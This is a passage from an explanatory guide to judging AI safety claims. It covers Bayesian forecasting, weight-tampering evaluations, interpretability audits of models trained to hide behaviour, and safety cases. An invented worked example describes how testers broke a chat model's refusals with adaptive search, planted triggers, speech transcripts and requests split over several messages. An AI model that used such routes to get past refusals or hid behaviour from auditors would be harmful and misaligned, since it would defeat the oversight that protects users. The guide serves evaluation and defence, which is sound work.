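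Testing on fresh kinds of change, meaning kinds that didn't influence the design, mainly supports coverage, because it checks whether safety extends to them. It also supports scope if the fresh kinds come from real use. But there are usually few of them. Even if a tester drew three kinds at random and the model passed all three, the zero-failure bound would be consistent with failure on up to 63% of all kinds. Fresh kinds may also resemble the old ones more than they seem to, as when several rewordings come from the same translation software.

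A forecast stated before the test can make the result more informative. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula for how much new evidence adds. Let $C$ be the safety claim, $E_1$ the existing evidence and $E_2$ the new result. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_2, E_1)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}.$$

The claim that a margin is genuine becomes most probable when it correctly predicts a result that would otherwise be surprising. Suppose the developer gives the claim a probability of 50% and forecasts that the model will refuse at least half of the requests in a new language. If the forecast is certain to be correct when the claim is true and 98% likely to be correct when it is false, its overall probability of being correct is 99%. A correct forecast then raises the claim's probability only to 50.5%.

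A bolder forecast is that the model will answer at most one of 200 harmful requests in the new language. If the claim starts at 50%, and this result has a 90% chance when the claim is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the overall chance of the result is 60%. A correct forecast then multiplies the claim's probability by 0.9/0.6, raising it from 50% to 75%.

The calculation also shows why the forecast has to be made before the result is known. Someone who has seen the result can always choose a forecast that fits, whether or not the claim is true, so a match is no evidence for the claim. Publishing only the successful forecasts weakens the evidence in a similar way. It also helps to compare each forecast with a simple alternative, such as assuming that the new model will fail as often as the old one.

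### Testing with more access than users have

Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models by letting testers alter a model's weights or internal activations. If a model stayed safe under such changes, it would probably also withstand attacks from people who can only type prompts.

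Researchers used eight methods to suppress dangerous knowledge in Llama-3-8B and saved the model at eight stages of each. Adding a model published by another group gave them 65 models. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the input and six kinds of tampering. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of retraining did at least as well as the best input attack.

Che and colleagues also tried an attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the authors affiliated with the institute could see, a good example of a fresh perturbation. Retraining did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. This slightly lower figure is probably a better guide to unknown attacks, but it is still a rough one because the models are far from 65 independent tests. Nearly all of them came from eight methods, and all came from one original model.

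No theorem guarantees that tampering is the harsher test. The set of altered weights doesn't contain the set of altered prompts, so the lowest score under altered weights needn't be below the lowest score under altered prompts. The five exceptions show that tampering isn't always harsher in practice.

The tampering test can also be too harsh to be useful. With the suppression method that Che and colleagues rated best, the strongest input attack raised the model's score on questions about the dangerous topic only from 26% to 28%, where guessing gives 25%. Tampering raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. Every method that preserved the model's general abilities failed in a similar way. A developer who required models to pass this test would reject nearly all of them, including some that input attacks might never break.

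If people can use a model only through a chat service, passing a tampering test therefore supports coverage, but failing it doesn't settle the claim about prompts. If the model's weights are published, tampering is part of the perturbation set, so failing refutes the claim. *TamperBench* (2026) runs tampering attacks and also measures general ability, which helps testers spot models that resist tampering only because they no longer work properly.

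Milder tampering may be more useful for prediction. When Che and colleagues retrained the models on harmless text or removed some of their weights, the amount of knowledge the models regained correlated with the success of input attacks. In one comparison, adding tampering results to input-attack data raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case results from 0.77 to 0.83. This improvement is modest and comes from versions of a single model.

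### Explanations that predict where safety fails

An explanation supports coverage best when it also predicts where safety will fail, as the theorem about the Borwein integrals does.

An explanation can also fit the tested cases by coincidence. Both "the model refuses any request about a break-in" and "the model refuses only requests about future break-ins" fit the five refusals of the burglary request. An explanation devised to fit the tests has no more support than the pattern it describes until someone tests a case on which the rival explanations disagree, which here is a past-tense request. If the model answers it, the first explanation is wrong and the second has made a correct prediction, although the tester should still test several other past-tense requests.

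Researchers hope to base such predictions on interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. In AuditBench, tools that read or altered a model's activations had mixed results. They raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made little difference for models trained on conversations. Altering activations to make the model more honest lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

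Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the investigator sometimes failed to separate from noise or turn into the right guess. A better investigator might get more out of the same tools, but for now, finding nothing with them is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior.

An explanation is more reliable if it can be turned into a *compact proof*, in which knowledge of a network's structure replaces most of the case-by-case checking. Suppose a network contains 150 copies of the two-ReLU network from the section on proofs, each with its own inputs, and computes

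$$h = 301 - \sum_{i=1}^{150}(a_i + b_i).$$

A verifier that doesn't recognise the copies might have to consider up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but someone who does needs to study only one copy. In each copy, $a_i + b_i$ is at most 2, so the total is at most 300 and $h$ is at least 1.

If the explanation is only approximately right, small errors add up. Suppose each copy slightly affects the others, so that each sum can exceed 2 by up to 0.01. The total can then be 1.5 higher, and the proven bound falls from 1 to −0.5, which no longer proves that the network is safe, although it may be. Nobody has an explanation of a chat model's refusals precise enough to attempt a proof like this.

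### Applying the criteria to one claim

Suppose a developer claims that a user who makes up to 500 attempts, in any wording, can't get its chat model to explain how to break into a building. The developer has tested 200 requests in 20 rewordings each and then run an adaptive attack with 500 attempts per request. Neither produced a harmful reply. Independent testers now carry out these checks. The results are invented for this example.

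| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Send the judge 100 known harmful replies | It catches 92 |
| Attack 40 copies of the model that comply after a planted phrase | The search breaks 38, random rewording breaks 4 |
| Attack 40 copies in which another team planted failures differently | The search breaks 18 |
| Allow more attempts on each of the 200 requests | 5 succeed by 2,000 attempts and 46 by 10,000 |
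| Try Welsh, after forecasting at most 1 failure in 200 | 0 failures |
| Try speech transcripts, after the same forecast | 9 failures |
| Retrain the model briefly on harmful answers | 171 of 200 requests get a harmful reply |
| Spread a request over several messages, where the developer's explanation predicts failure | 31 of 100 get a harmful reply |
| Repeat the original tests on the compressed copy that users will get | 0 failures |

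The judge's errors matter little here. If we count requests rather than rewordings, the zero-failure bound on the original sample is 1.5%, and dividing by the judge's catch rate raises it to 1.6%. The planted failures are more worrying because the search seems excellent at finding one kind but misses more than half of the other. Its failure to break the real model within 500 attempts is therefore only moderate evidence of robustness. The search did break the model with more attempts, so the limit of 500 is an essential part of the claim.

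The speech transcripts and the requests spread over several messages refute the claim as stated, because both are ways for a user to word the request. The result for spread-out requests also supports the developer's explanation, which correctly predicted a weakness. The retraining result is a strong reason not to publish the weights, but it doesn't show what users can achieve with prompts.

The developer could narrow the claim to single typed requests to the compressed copy, within 500 attempts. The narrower claim would be consistent with every result in the table, but the developer would have chosen its limits to exclude the failures that testers happened to find. Two of the three new ways of asking got past the model, and a fourth might too, so the narrower claim needs its own new test.

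The developer could instead retrain the model to refuse transcripts and spread-out requests. Retraining would change the weights, so the old results would no longer establish the new model's margin. Transcripts and spread-out requests would no longer be fresh tests either.

### Recording the remaining doubts

Some doubts will remain after these checks, and a developer can record them in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0, a method that treats each objection as a possible *defeater* of the argument. Until the developer has dealt with a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim.

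The developer can refute a defeater with evidence or change the system or the argument to remove it. The developer can also explicitly accept a minor remaining doubt after assessing the likelihood and severity of the harm. In the invented example, the search's poor result on the second set of planted failures is too serious to count as minor, so the developer should improve the search or claim less. The doubt that users might start sending transcripts is a *contextual doubt*, a category Barrett and colleagues propose adding for circumstances outside the developer's control. Monitoring after release can help with such doubts, but it may miss the new kinds of failure it is supposed to catch.

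It is tempting to combine the doubts into one number. Suppose the developer assigns the narrower claim these probabilities: 98% for detection, 80% for coverage, 90% for scope and 95% for sameness. If the premises are independent, the probability that all four hold is

$$0.98 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 67\%.$$

A more cautious estimate adds up the doubts about the four premises. These are 2%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which total 37%, so the probability that all four hold is at least 63%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but this lower bound doesn't require it, because the chance that at least one premise fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

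High confidence in the whole argument requires even higher confidence in each part. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven parts and found that 95% confidence overall would require about 99.3% in each. They doubt that developers can reach that level when the parts involve judgements about the future, such as whether executives would really take a model offline.

Barrett and colleagues tried estimating the probability that possible objections (defeaters) were sound by using a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini with different assigned roles. For seven of eight defeaters, the panel's estimate was between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs gave similar answers. This makes the method reproducible, but copies of one model can share the same mistake. The panel had done well on 100 forecasting questions with known answers, which is some evidence of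 accuracy, though those questions weren't about safety cases.

Barrett and colleagues recommend having people outside the company look for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, since a developer building a case for its own system has a motive to overlook them. Reporting a combined probability can further discourage developers from looking. Each additional uncertain claim lowers that probability, so a developer who examines an argument thoroughly may report less confidence than one who hardly looks. Readers should therefore compare the lists of doubts before the combined probabilities.
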